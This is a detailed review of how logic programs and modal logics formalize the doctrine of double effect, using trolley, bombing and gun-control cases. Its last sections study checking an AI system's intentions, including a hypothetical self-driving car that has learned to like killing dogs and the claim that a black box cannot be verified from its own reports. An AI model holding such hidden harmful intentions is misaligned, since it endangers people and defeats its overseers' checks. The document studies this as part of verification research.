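A longer paper by Pereira and Saptawijaya, *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, describes a working prototype called QUALM. It records each imagined change at a time between two real states, such as 1.01, and cancels it slightly later, such as at 1.02. The program therefore never has to delete rules, which it may still need to explain its conclusions.

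The procedure checks only the means condition. Neither program counts casualties, so tactical bombing counts as permissible however many civilians it kills. The programmer decides in advance that the deaths are bad and, by writing `enemy_terrorized :- civilians_killed`, that the terror bomber needs the civilians dead.

### The loop and the doctrine of triple effect

Pereira and Saptawijaya write Thomson's loop variant, in which only the man's body keeps the trolley from reaching the five, as three rules and a fact:

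`saved :- hit`

`hit :- trolley_on_side, man_on_side`

`trolley_on_side :- divert`

`man_on_side`

In a comparison case called Loop-Push, the side track starts out empty and the agent also pushes a man onto it. Only the last line of the program changes, to `man_on_side :- push`. If the program removes the collision, the five die in both cases, so double effect forbids diverting the trolley in both.

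In a 2007 study by the psychologist Marc Hauser and colleagues, which Pereira and Saptawijaya cite, 56% of respondents allowed diverting the trolley in the plain Loop case. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to accommodate this verdict. It forbids acting in order to bring about a harm but can permit acting because the harm will occur. On this view, the bystander diverts the trolley because it will hit the man, not in order to hit him.

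To separate the two doctrines, Pereira and Saptawijaya add another counterfactual: if nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him. This is valid in Loop-Push because the side track would be empty without the push. It is not valid in the Loop case because nobody pushed the man and the program contains no explanation for a push. They conclude that triple effect permits diverting the trolley in the Loop case and forbids it in Loop-Push.

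The program tests whether a further act put the man on the track, whereas Kamm asks about the agent's reasons, and the two tests can give different answers. In the Loop case, a bystander who hates the man and diverts the trolley to crush him would pass the program's test. So would the terror bomber, since the civilians already live in the city and no further act put them there. Pereira and Saptawijaya do not apply triple effect to the bombing cases. They say their aim is to show that counterfactuals can express both doctrines, not to defend either.

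### A killing labelled intentional by hand

An earlier program of theirs, from 2007, handled the trolley cases without counterfactuals. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, objected that its rules already contained the answer. They quote the rules that describe the outcome of throwing the switch and of pushing the man:

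`end(saveMen, niKill(N)) :- turnSide, kill(N)`

`end(saveMen, iKill(N)) :- human(X), stopTrain(X), kill(N)`

The label `iKill` means an intentional killing, and `niKill` means an unintentional one. A further constraint rules out any option that leads to an `iKill`. The program forbids the push because the programmer wrote `iKill` in the rule for pushing. Swapping the two labels would reverse the verdicts without changing anything about the trolley or the people.

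Berreby and colleagues point out that the description "a human stops the train and someone dies" doesn't indicate whether the killing was intentional. A programmer could label the same description either way. They add that each new case needs a new program, even if it shares most of its facts with an old one, and that the program states the link between an act and its results instead of inferring it.

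### A model of the world without moral terms

To address this, they split the program into one part that describes the world without any moral terms and another that applies the doctrine to whatever happens in that world.

The description of the world uses the event calculus, a logical framework that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986 for working out how events change facts over time. A fluent is a fact that can be true at one time and false at another, such as the trolley being on a certain stretch of track. For each event, the programmer lists its preconditions, which are the fluents that must hold for it to happen, and the fluents it makes true or false. Some events are actions, which happen only if the agent chooses them, while others are automatic and happen as soon as their preconditions hold.

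In the trolley model, the trolley starts on section 0 of the main track, with five people on section 4. One person is on section 3 of the side track and another is on a bridge. The model has only four kinds of event: throwing the switch, pushing someone, the trolley rolling to the next section, and a crash. When the trolley and a group of people are on the same section, a crash kills the group and stops the trolley. If the agent pushes the person on the bridge onto section 2, the trolley reaches that person two steps later, crashes and never gets to section 4.

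The program then traces two causal relations, consequence and prevention. A second event is a consequence of a first if the first makes true a fluent that the second needs, either directly or through a chain of automatic events. The first event prevents the second if it removes something the second needs, everything else the second needs is in place, and the second does not happen. In the push case, the crash with the man prevents the crash with the five.

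The ethical part starts from a list of rights, which here contains only staying alive. An event is undesirable if it ends a right, desirable if it establishes one, and otherwise indifferent. The doctrine then becomes a set of rules for when an act is forbidden.

| Condition | An act is forbidden if | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | It is itself undesirable | Passes: it only moves the trolley | Passes: it only moves the man |
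| Means and intention | It leads to a bad event that causes a good one or prevents another bad one | Passes: the crash with the worker prevents nothing | Fails: the crash with the man prevents the crash with the five |
| Proportionality | A bad event it brings about involves more people than a good result it achieves | Passes: one against five | Passes: one against five |

The means and proportionality conditions each need four rules, because an agent can do good by causing a good event or preventing a bad one, and can do harm by causing a bad event or preventing a good one. The table gives the means rules only for harms that the agent causes.

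Berreby and colleagues consider using an event as a means equivalent to intending it, so their program uses the same rules for both. It would therefore permit someone to throw the switch partly to kill an enemy, because doing so violates only the intention condition.

The proportionality rule compares events in pairs and never adds them up. It would permit an act that killed six people in six separate crashes to prevent one crash that would kill five, because each comparison sets one death against five. HERA would reject the act, since the total is −6 + 5 = −1. The rule works as expected in the ordinary switch case. When Berreby and colleagues put more people on the side track than on the main track, throwing the switch becomes impermissible.

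The program must choose exactly one of the two acts and cannot choose to do nothing. The constraint against impermissible acts leaves only the switch.

### Whether the counterfactual programs answer the objection

The central part of the objection does not hold for the counterfactual programs. Neither bombing program has a rule that labels the killing intentional, and the same test applies to both. The verdicts differ because the deaths occur at different places in the chain of causes.

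Pereira and Saptawijaya say that a single program could hold both bombing raids, and that they kept the two programs separate only for clarity. The objection that every case needs its own program is therefore less serious than it looks. They also say that ruling out acts by a constraint, as their 2007 program did, requires the programmer to describe the case in enough detail for the constraint to apply. The counterfactual test does not require that detail.

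But a rule such as `saved :- hit` is already a conclusion about one particular case. To write it, the programmer had to work out that the man's body would stop the trolley and so spare the five. Berreby and colleagues' program derives this from general facts about trolleys and crashes. If the agent pushed the man onto section 5, beyond the five, their program would derive that the trolley hits the five first and the push saves nobody. Pereira and Saptawijaya would have to notice this themselves and rewrite the rule.

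General facts can be wrong too. In the output that Berreby and colleagues print for the switch case, the trolley is on both tracks for one time step. The five survive only because rolling along the side track takes priority over rolling along the main one. Their model has no moral labels, but its verdict still depends on someone describing the events correctly.

### Deleting the harm or following its path

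Pereira and Saptawijaya test whether a harm is a means to a good result by removing the harm and checking whether the good result still occurs. Berreby and colleagues instead trace the causal path from the harm to the good result. The two methods can give different answers about the same act.

Deleting a harm fails to show that it was a means if another harm would have achieved the same end. In another of Pereira and Saptawijaya's examples, two allied countries carry out a terror bombing together, and either country's killings are enough to terrorize the enemy. If the program deletes only one country's killings, the other's still end the war. The program would therefore count each country's killings as a side effect, even though the war ended only because of the killings. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this by deleting both at once, reasoning that the allies are in effect a single agent. This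 reasoning does not cover two countries that bomb independently.

Berreby and colleagues reject simple counterfactual dependence for this reason, using the example of the two rock throwers. On their account, one country's killings terrorized the enemy and the terror ended the war, whatever the other country did. They still need counterfactuals in the trolley cases, where the good result is a crash that does not happen and no chain of actual events leads to it. To find that one crash prevented another, the program has to consider causal links that did not occur, such as the trolley rolling on from section 2 to section 4.

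Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, give path-tracing a more exact basis. They argue that much work in the field avoids the problem of causation. Some models make the death a direct effect of pulling the lever, which treats pulling it much like shooting someone. Others compare the world before and after the act and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shot one of the people just before the trolley turned, such a model would attribute that death to the person who pulled the lever.

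They use the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for injury cases. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In their example, two factories discharge wastewater into a lake, and either discharge alone would leave a village without drinking water. If both discharge at once, the but-for test implies that neither caused the harm, since the other would have caused it anyway. Under NESS, both are causes. If the first discharge cuts off the water before the second arrives, only the first is a cause under NESS.

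To apply this test, their program works backwards from the outcome. For a single fact, it finds the event that last made the fact true. If that event was automatic, the program looks for what triggered it, and continues until it reaches the agents' actions. An event doesn't count as a cause of a fact that was already true, so pressing a switch when the light is already on doesn't cause the light to be on. Berreby and colleagues' 2015 rule would count the press as a cause, because the rule checks only that the event has the effect and that the fact holds afterwards. Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their program finds exactly the causes that meet their definition.

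They do not use Halpern's remedy because holding some facts fixed can produce a situation that the model's laws rule out. They quote Halpern admitting that one such step is "sort of violating the way the world works".

Researchers who agree on tracing events still disagree about which events are causes. Sarmiento and colleagues describe a circuit that shocks a person if the power is on and at least one of three switches is closed. The first switch starts closed, but someone opens it as someone else closes the second. Then two more people close the third switch and turn on the power. Sarmiento and colleagues count closing the second and third switches and turning on the power as causes of the shock. They say a 2018 definition by Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski would also count closing the first switch, although it is open when the current flows.

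*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* starts from a simpler definition, in which the cause is the action that turns the effect from false to true, provided no later action reverses it. The definition allows only one action at a time, so it cannot represent two factories discharging at once.

Path-tracing can also classify a harm as a means when it isn't one. Suppose that in the switch case the trolley only injures the worker, and an ambulance then arrives and treats him. If health is on the list of rights, Berreby and colleagues' 2015 rules classify the crash as a bad event and the treatment as a good one. Because the crash led to the treatment, the means rule forbids throwing the switch. The rules would permit the same act if no ambulance came. Pereira and Saptawijaya's test avoids this error because it checks only whether the harm was needed for the goal the programmer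 named, in this case saving the five.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) argues that NESS also needs a counterfactual condition. A factor counts as a cause only if some alternative to it would not have produced the same outcome along the same path or a shorter version of that path. On this definition, the crash is not a cause of the worker's later health, because he would have been healthy all along without it.

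Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, combine the two methods differently. Their program first traces the causal paths, then runs counterfactual tests only on the links it finds. One test checks whether the result would have occurred if the agent had chosen otherwise and everyone else had acted as before. Another checks whether the result would have occurred without the agent's act, whatever anyone did.

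In the overloaded boat case, this program could find both that the crew caused the man's death by throwing him overboard and that he would have died anyway, which HERA's but-for test could not do. Berreby and colleagues think that people tend to be less responsible for a harm that would have happened anyway, but are not always excused. For example, a gang member who commits a murder cannot escape condemnation by saying that another member would have done it.

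The 2018 program also treats an omission as an event that occurs when an agent could have acted but did not. An omission has the opposite effects to the act, so failing to turn off a light causes the light to stay on. This lets the program evaluate doing nothing, which the 2015 version left out.

Deletion can find the same causes as the NESS test if the tester looks for minimal sets of conditions whose joint removal prevents the outcome, instead of deleting one condition at a time. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing harm in systems of many agents, proves that a condition belongs to one of these sets exactly when it passes the NESS test. The proof covers monotone models, where making another condition true can never make the outcome false. For the two allied countries, the only such set contains both countries' killings, the pair that Pereira and Saptawijaya chose by hand.

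The proof does not cover preemption, as in the boat case. It also does not cover the case of the injured worker, because the crash first takes away his health and then brings the ambulance that restores it.

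## Checking an act with a logic of belief and intention

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, wrote the doctrine of double effect in a logic with separate operators for belief, knowledge, desire, intention and obligation. Their program can derive an intention from an agent's other attitudes, which none of the programs described so far does. HERA's user lists the intended consequences by hand, and Berreby and colleagues treat intending a harm as equivalent to using it as a means.

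They object that logic programs let one name for a thing replace another everywhere. If Moe owns the knife, an agent who knows only that the knife's owner is the killer is then wrongly credited with knowing that Moe is the killer. This objection has less force against Pereira and Saptawijaya than it may seem, because their bombing programs contain no statements about what anybody knows or intends, so the faulty substitution cannot occur in them. For the same reason, the programs cannot check the intention condition.

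### The calculus and its prover

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the deontic cognitive event calculus ("deontic" means concerning duties). This logic is built on the event calculus, which Berreby and colleagues also used. Every symbol has a type, such as agent, moment, action type or fluent. The modal operators include P for perception, K for knowledge, B for belief, D for desire, I for intention and O for obligation, as well as operators for common knowledge and for one agent telling another something. The formula O(a, t, φ, χ) means that in circumstances φ, agent a ought at time t to bring about χ. The operator includes the circumstances because the simpler "it ought to be that χ" of standard deontic logic leads to well-known contradictions.

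Logicians often explain such operators by possible worlds, so that an agent knows something if it is true in every world consistent with the agent's information. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject this and define each operator by the inferences it allows in a proof. Their rules imply, for example, that an agent knows what it perceives, that what it knows is true, and that it knows everything that follows from what it knows. They admit that the last assumption does not hold for people, but think it fits organizations and other deliberate planners better.

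A computer can prove things in this logic quickly if it treats the operators as ordinary predicates, but that allows the faulty substitution. Encoding all the proof rules in ordinary first-order logic prevents the substitution but can be "excruciatingly slow". RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver* sketches a third method, used by the lab's prover of the same name. ShadowProver replaces each modal statement with a meaningless placeholder, its "shadow", and passes the result to an ordinary theorem prover called SNARK. If SNARK finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the modal rules to the premises to derive new ones and tries again. In the knife case, `K(a, Killer(owner(knife)))` becomes something like `S1`, which no longer contains "owner(knife)", so SNARK can't replace it with "Moe".

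The search for a proof may never end, because first-order logic is undecidable, which means that no program can determine for every statement whether it follows from given premises. HERA's checks can be slow on large models, but they always finish. The authors expect to manage the problem as engineers do in software verification, where provers face the same limit.

### Four conditions in symbols and a fifth in words

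The program checks an act α that agent a performs at time t in situation σ. Γ is the set of background axioms, and μ(f, y) is the utility of fluent f at time y. The horizon H is the last moment covered by the check. `Start` is the set of fluents the act makes true, and `End` is the set it makes false. Γ ⊢ φ means the program can prove φ from Γ, and Γ ⊬ φ means it cannot.

| Condition | Formula | In words |
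|---|---|---|
| F1 | `Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))` | The act is not forbidden |
| F2 | `Γ ⊢ Σ[y=t+1..H] ( Σ[f∈Start] μ(f,y) − Σ[f∈End] μ(f,y) ) > γ` | The net utility is greater than a positive threshold γ |
| F3a | `Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(good, y))` for some good fluent in `Start`, or `Γ ⊢ I(a, t, ¬Holds(bad, y))` for some bad fluent in `End` | The agent intends at least one good effect |
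| F3b | `Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(bad, y))` for every bad fluent in `Start`, and `Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬Holds(good, y))` for every good fluent in `End` | The agent intends no bad effect |
| F4 | `Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(bad, t1), Holds(good, t2))`, with three parallel formulas for fluents that do not hold | No bad effect is a means to a good one |

The table omits a negation that the paper prints before O in F1. With the negation, an act would pass only if the program could not prove that the act is allowed. Deleting it lets an act pass unless the program can prove that the act is prohibited. Another repair would keep the negation and change ⊬ to ⊢, so that an act would pass only if the program could prove that it is allowed. If the axioms don't mention an act, the first repair lets it pass and the second blocks it, which makes the second safer for a dangerous machine.

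F3b has a similar gap. It requires only that the program fail to prove that the agent has a bad intention, so an agent passes if its intentions are missing from the axioms.

The fifth condition is new to formal versions of the doctrine. It requires that, if the act has bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different and it did not have to act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left this unformalized in the first paper because it involves reasoning about what the agent would do in other situations. They take it to mean that the act is unavoidable, but reluctance and unavoidability are different. A bystander may be delighted that the only way to save five people kills her enemy, and someone else may regret a killing that he could have avoided. Requiring unavoidability would fill a gap, because F1 to F4 never compare the act with its alternatives. Like HERA, they would permit diverting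 the trolley onto the worker even with a harmless second lever in reach.

### Removing the people a harm involves

The operator ▷ in F4 stands for "is a means to". To test whether a harm is a means, the program removes the people and things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still happens. The definition has three parts:

- ⊙(f) is the set of names in fluent f. For `hungry(jack)` it is {jack}, and for `married(jack, sister(mary))` it is {jack, sister(mary), mary}.
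- ⊗(Γ, θ) is what remains of Γ after the program deletes every formula that mentions anything in the set θ.
- Suppose Γ proves that f holds at t1 and that g holds at a later time t2. Then f is a means to g if ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) proves ¬Holds(g, t2).

The last line uses the intended reading, ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)), where the paper prints Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)). The printed version inverts the test. The operation ⊗ already deletes the formulas that mention the victim, so subtracting its result from Γ leaves only those formulas. In the footbridge case, the program would have to use only the facts about the man on the bridge to work out whether the people on the track survive. The paper explains that the program removes the formulas about the entities in f, so the subtraction sign must be a mistake.

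The test also needs a logic in which removing a premise can produce a new conclusion. In ordinary logic, Γ proves everything that any part of Γ proves, so if Γ proved that the people on the track survive and a part of Γ proved that they die, Γ would contradict itself. The event calculus avoids this by assuming that nothing changes unless some event changes it. If the program deletes the man who blocks the trolley from Γ, it can conclude that the trolley keeps rolling.

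This formalizes Thomson's test of imagining that the victim vanishes, and it too counts the man in the loop as a means. It has one clear advantage over deleting a single event, because removing the man removes his body, his fall and his death together. The bystander on the footbridge therefore cannot argue that the plan needed only the man's body. In the overloaded boat, by contrast, HERA's verdict depended on whether the modeller gave a bad utility to the man's being in the sea or only to his death.

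But Foot's potholers would benefit if the fat man vanished from the mouth of the cave, because they could then walk out. The test therefore counts his death as a side effect of blowing him up. It permits killing anyone who is merely in the way and forbids killing only those whose presence is useful. That is sensible for self-defence, since the person under attack would be safe if the attacker vanished, but it is wrong for the potholers if Foot is right.

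Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give an awkward example. Someone hits a window with a bat, and the window breaks. Removing the entities in the first effect, the hit, removes both the bat and the window. No window breaks, so the program correctly counts the hit as a means, but partly because there is no window left to break. They concede that the definition is unintuitive when two effects share an object, but say it still works.

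Deleting every formula that mentions the affected person can make the program count a side effect as a means. Suppose a vaccination makes Anna's arm sore the next day and makes her immune two weeks later. The soreness contributes nothing to the immunity. But without the formulas that mention Anna, the program can no longer derive that she becomes immune, so it counts the soreness as a means and F4 forbids the vaccination. Any treatment with an early side effect on the patient faces the same problem. HERA's method of deleting only the soreness gives the right answer here.

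### The two trolley runs

The tests of the program used a switch case and a footbridge case, each with two people in danger instead of five. The trolley moves along track 1, where P1 stands at position 4 and P2 at position 5. In the switch case, the agent can divert the trolley from position 3 to the start of track 2, where it will kill P3. In the footbridge case, the agent can push P3 onto position 3 of track 1, which kills P3 and stops the trolley. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5.

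| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating events without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating events with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s: holds | 0.055 s: fails |

ShadowProver took another 0.57 seconds to verify F1, F3a and F3b for both scenarios together. The push failed F4 and nothing else.

At a single time step, the utility sum in F2 includes the one death the act starts, worth −1. If the act also ends two deaths, worth −2 in total, the sum is −1 − (−2) = 1, which exceeds 0.5. However, P1 and P2 are alive when the agent acts, so on a literal reading `End` is empty, the sum is −1, and F2 forbids both acts. The calculation must therefore count prevented deaths as ended. The program could identify them by comparing the run with the act and the run without it.

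F2 adds up the results for every time step until the horizon. A death has a utility of −1 at each moment, so the total for throwing the switch is 1 over one step and 10 over ten. The same threshold therefore becomes easier to pass as the horizon gets longer. If the threshold is 0.5, an act with a net benefit of 0.1 per step fails over five steps, because its total must exceed 0.5, but passes over six. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that a longer horizon gives a stronger doctrine. This is true of F3b and F4, which then cover more effects, but F2 can become weaker.

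### Where the intention comes from

The program derives the agent's intention to save P1 and P2 from an obligation that the modeller includes in the axioms. In this trolley situation, the agent ought to ensure that neither of them dies. Under rule R14 of the calculus, an agent intends to fulfil an obligation if it has the obligation, believes that it has it, and believes that it is in the relevant circumstances. The agent therefore intends both people to survive, which satisfies F3a.

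Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred the agent to derive the obligation from more basic premises. They defend supplying it directly by comparing this to experiments in which researchers explicitly ask people to save those on the track. Still, the program takes only one step, from a duty their modeller supplies to an intention, which HERA's user supplies directly.

That step is not enough to show that the push violates the intention condition, although on the usual reading the push does violate it. R14 produces an intention only from an obligation, and no obligation in the axioms concerns P3's death. The program therefore cannot prove that the agent intends to harm P3, so the push passes F3b.

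F3a also requires that F2 still hold after the program removes the other good effects, though the paper states this only in words. "Other" must mean the good effects that the agent doesn't intend, so an agent can't justify a killing by a benefit it doesn't intend. If the agent intended to save only P1, the program would ignore P2's survival, the sum would drop to −1 + 1 = 0, and throwing the switch would be impermissible.

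The separate operator for intention is useful when an agent has a bad motive. If the modeller adds that the agent intends P3's death, F3b forbids throwing the switch, while Berreby and colleagues' program would still permit it. Neither run includes such an agent. Their verdicts differ only because of F4, which tests for means by deleting formulas and simulating events. That test does not depend on the operators for belief and intention. The runs show that the modal version is fast enough on small cases, but the trolley verdicts can be reached without it.

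The agents in the model also cannot reason about the doctrine itself, because the formula that combines F1 to F4 refers to what the program can prove and so lies outside the calculus. An engineer can establish that an act complies, but the calculus cannot express that one agent knows another's act to be permissible. The authors planned to extend the calculus to express this.

### The claim to cover triple effect

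Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe the doctrine of triple effect as allowing harm as a means so long as the agent does not explicitly intend it. They say that their version of double effect "subsumes" this doctrine through the means condition, and that they have produced the first computational simulations of triple effect.

Their claim is true in the limited sense that any act that passes F1 to F4 also passes the list without F4, so a version that allows unintended harm as a means permits everything theirs does. But Kamm proposed triple effect to permit acts that double effect forbids, above all diverting the trolley in the loop case. F4 forbids this because the man on the loop counts as a means under it. Neither of the two runs includes a loop, although Pereira and Saptawijaya had modelled one.

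Formalizing triple effect would require dropping F4, but the push would then become permissible, since F4 was the only condition it failed. A new rule that agents intend whatever means they choose would forbid the push again, but it would also forbid diverting the trolley in the loop. The calculus would need to express Kamm's distinction between acting in order to hit the man and acting because the trolley will hit him, which a single operator for intention does not do.

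### Formalizing reluctance

*Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) revisits the fifth condition and splits it into a desire and a belief. The agent must desire to be in a situation where at least one permitted act has no bad effects, and must believe that if it were in one, it would not perform the harmful act.

The belief contains a counterfactual, so the paper adds a rule for proving "if φ were true, ψ would be true". The program looks for a subset of its premises that is consistent with φ and, together with φ, proves ψ. In the paper's example, the premises are that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. To prove that Socrates would not be human if he were not mortal, the program keeps the first premise and drops the second.

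The rule accepts too many counterfactuals because it lets the program keep any consistent part of the premises. If the program instead keeps "Socrates is human" and drops the general law, it can prove that Socrates would still be human if he were not mortal. Both counterfactuals are then provable, though they contradict each other. Similarly, if the agent believes that it will throw the switch, the program can keep that belief and prove that the agent believes it would throw the switch even if a harmless option existed.

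The paper's evaluation could not have revealed this. It used 16 small problems written for the test, with 2 to 15 premises each. In each one, the program had to prove one counterfactual and reject another whose conclusion was a contradiction, so the test included no false counterfactual with a consistent conclusion. The proofs took 2.5 seconds on average and the rejections took 19.7, with a maximum of about two minutes. In the worst case, the program has to try every subset of its premises, which means 32,768 subsets for 15 premises and about 550 billion for the 39 formulas of the switch scenario.

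For the moral dilemmas, *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* reports about 0.78 seconds to derive the desire and 8.378 seconds to derive the belief. Both proofs rely on axioms that agents should never do what is forbidden and that, outside a dilemma, they will choose an act with only good effects. These axioms also apply to an agent who hates P3, so the program assumes the reluctance that the fifth condition is supposed to check.

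Combining this condition with the other four also takes more than adding a formula. The paper proves its general results for logics in which a new premise never removes an old conclusion, but F4's test for means works only in a logic where a new premise can remove one.

### Guns, uncertainty and a Kantian successor

*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) applies the calculus to a proposed AI that controls whether a gun can fire. In the first of two simulations, a man tries to shoot innocent people. The program proves that the shooting would prevent the victims from pursuing any of their goals, which is the paper's explanation of why killing is wrong. It finds no exception under double effect and locks the gun in less than a second. In the second simulation, the police shoot the attacker to save four officers. The program takes three seconds to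 prove that double effect permits the shooting, and leaves the gun unlocked.

The entity-removal test from 2017 would support the second verdict, since the officers would be safe if the attacker vanished. But Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that such a system must be able to find out what the person holding the gun intends. An officer who privately wished to kill the man would pass F3b if the program failed to detect that wish. They also still describe the fifth condition as future work, although two of them had published a formula for it in 2017.

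The trolley axioms treat every outcome as certain, but the outcomes of firing a gun or driving a car are uncertain. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *Strength Factors* (2017) proposed a system for representing uncertainty in a calculus of this kind. *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents* (2023), a Rensselaer thesis, developed an inductive version of the calculus with its own automated reasoner, ShadowAdjudicator, and applied it to autonomous driving problems. RAIR Lab still lists the original calculus and ShadowProver among its projects, but lists its work on moral dilemmas under past projects.

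*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) uses a similar method for a different principle. It presents a logic for Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same maxim, meaning a plan of action together with its purpose. In one example, a job candidate plans to murder her rival to get the job and keep it securely. If every candidate did this, someone might murder her too, and her plan would fail. The logic cannot derive this from the maxim alone, so the modeller has to add an axiom that murdering a rival secures the job only if nobody else murders the murderer.

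## Finding the intentions of a system not built in logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord could derive their trolley agent's intentions because they had written an obligation into its axioms. Towards the end of their 2017 paper, they consider what information anyone would need from a system without axioms, such as a neural network trained to drive a car, to check it against the doctrine of double effect.

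### Two cars and a dog

They imagine two self-driving cars with the same utility function and available actions. Each car has to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. One is an ordinary car, but the other has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The doctrine permits the ordinary car's act and forbids the other's, although an observer could not tell the two cars apart.

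The example works only if "utility function" means the scale of good and bad that the checker uses. It can't mean the cars' own preferences, because a car that likes killing dogs has different preferences from the ordinary car.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that a checker needs access to a system's intentions at all times. They think a black box, which takes in sensor readings and puts out actions, is impossible to verify. An engineer could have the system report its intentions in words, but would then have to trust those reports. In a white box, the engineer can inspect everything the system believes and intends. They require at least a "gray box", which falls between the two. The engineer must be able to state at any moment what the system intends and which acts are forbidden to it. The rest of the system can be a planner, a neural network or anything else.

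Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject the suggestion that a checker could work out an agent's intentions from utilities alone. Winning a million dollars has a high utility, but most rational people don't intend to win it, because they know it is out of their reach. An intention also depends on at least the agent's estimate of its chances. They leave open how utility and this estimate combine.

A planner in the style of STRIPS, a standard way of writing planning problems, already nearly meets the requirement. It describes the world as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and lists of the facts it adds and deletes. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that makes a given goal true, so the checker can get the intention from the goal. The designer must supply the prohibitions separately, as a ranking of actions.

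The sketch identifies means using the definition that wrongly made Bob's wish for tea a means to Alice having hers. That definition can also miss a real means, because it applies only to the actions in the plan. If pushing the man off the footbridge is the whole plan, there is no later action that his death could make possible, so the checker can't count it as a means. For the death to count, the modeller would have to write the trolley's movements into the plan as if they were actions.

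Their other sketch concerns partially observable Markov decision processes, a common model for agents that collect rewards without seeing everything around them. The model treats each state of the world as a single unit. If the state after throwing the switch has a reward of 4, a reader can't tell from that number that five people lived and one died. A factored process separates the good effects from the bad by describing the state with several variables and adding up the utilities of their values, here 5 − 1. To supply the intentions, the designer adds goal states that the agent tries to reach while it collects rewards.

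In both sketches, the intention is whatever goal the designer entered. That is reasonable for a planner, which searches only for ways to reach that goal. But an agent trained by reward can pursue something its designer never specified, as the dog-killing car did.

### Intentions as reasons for acting

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, calculate an agent's intentions from its utilities and its beliefs about causes. They use structural causal influence models, which are causal graphs where some variables are the agent's decisions and others are its utilities. An agent intends an outcome if some alternative action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In simplified symbols, an agent that does a intends o if, for some alternative a′,

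`EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with o guaranteed)`

where EU is the agent's expected utility. If no single outcome is enough, the test looks for a set of outcomes that is enough and has no members to spare. Everything in that set counts as intended.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 3, and he doesn't care about the car. Starting the fire gives him 7 and leaving the garage alone gives him 0. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him 10, so he intends to get the payout. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. If the garage were certain to burn down anyway, leaving it alone would give him the same 7 as starting the fire, so he also intends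 the fire, as a means to the payout.

The definition can also distinguish the two cars. Suppose hitting the person is worth −10 to both, and the dog's death is worth −1 to the ordinary car and +1 to the dog-killing car. Hitting the dog therefore gives them −1 and +1. The table shows what each car would get by steering at the person instead, if certain outcomes were guaranteed.

| Guaranteed outcome | Ordinary car | Dog-killing car |
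|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | −10 |
| The person is unharmed | 0 | 0 |
| The dog dies | −11 | −9 |
| Both | −1 | +1 |

If the person is guaranteed to be unharmed, the ordinary car's alternative is at least as good as hitting the dog, so the car intends only to spare the person. The dog-killing car also needs a guarantee that the dog will die to get its +1, so it intends the dog's death too.

The definition may wrongly count welcome side effects as intended. If the car assigned the dog's death a value of only +0.01, the death would still count as intended, even though the car would have hit the dog anyway to spare the person. But a driver who is slightly pleased about an unavoidable accident has not obviously intended it.

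The million dollars are not a problem for Ward and colleagues' definition, since they prove that an agent never intends an outcome it believes it cannot influence. Under their definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket for the prize intends to win, however poor the odds, which seems right. An earlier definition by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts to settings with several agents, requires an intended outcome to be at least as good for the agent as any other possible one. Ward and colleagues object to this requirement with the example of a video recommender that earns most when a user falls asleep with the app running. On the earlier definition, the recommender intends people to watch only when they are asleep, which it can't bring about.

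The footbridge case is harder. Suppose the bystander wants as few deaths as possible, so pushing the man is worth −1 and refraining −5. If the trolley were certain to hit the man without a push, refraining would also be worth −1, so the bystander intends the collision. But if the man were certain to die in some other way, refraining would be worth −6, because his death alone does not stop the trolley, so the bystander doesn't intend the death. The formal definition therefore supports the potholers' excuse. The push violates the intention condition only if the modeller counts the collision as a harm or treats the collision and the death as one event.

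All these calculations need the agent's utilities and its own model of the world, which nobody can read directly from a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version that uses only behaviour. The experimenter guarantees an outcome, and if the agent changes its behaviour in response, the agent intended that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every such guarantee and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

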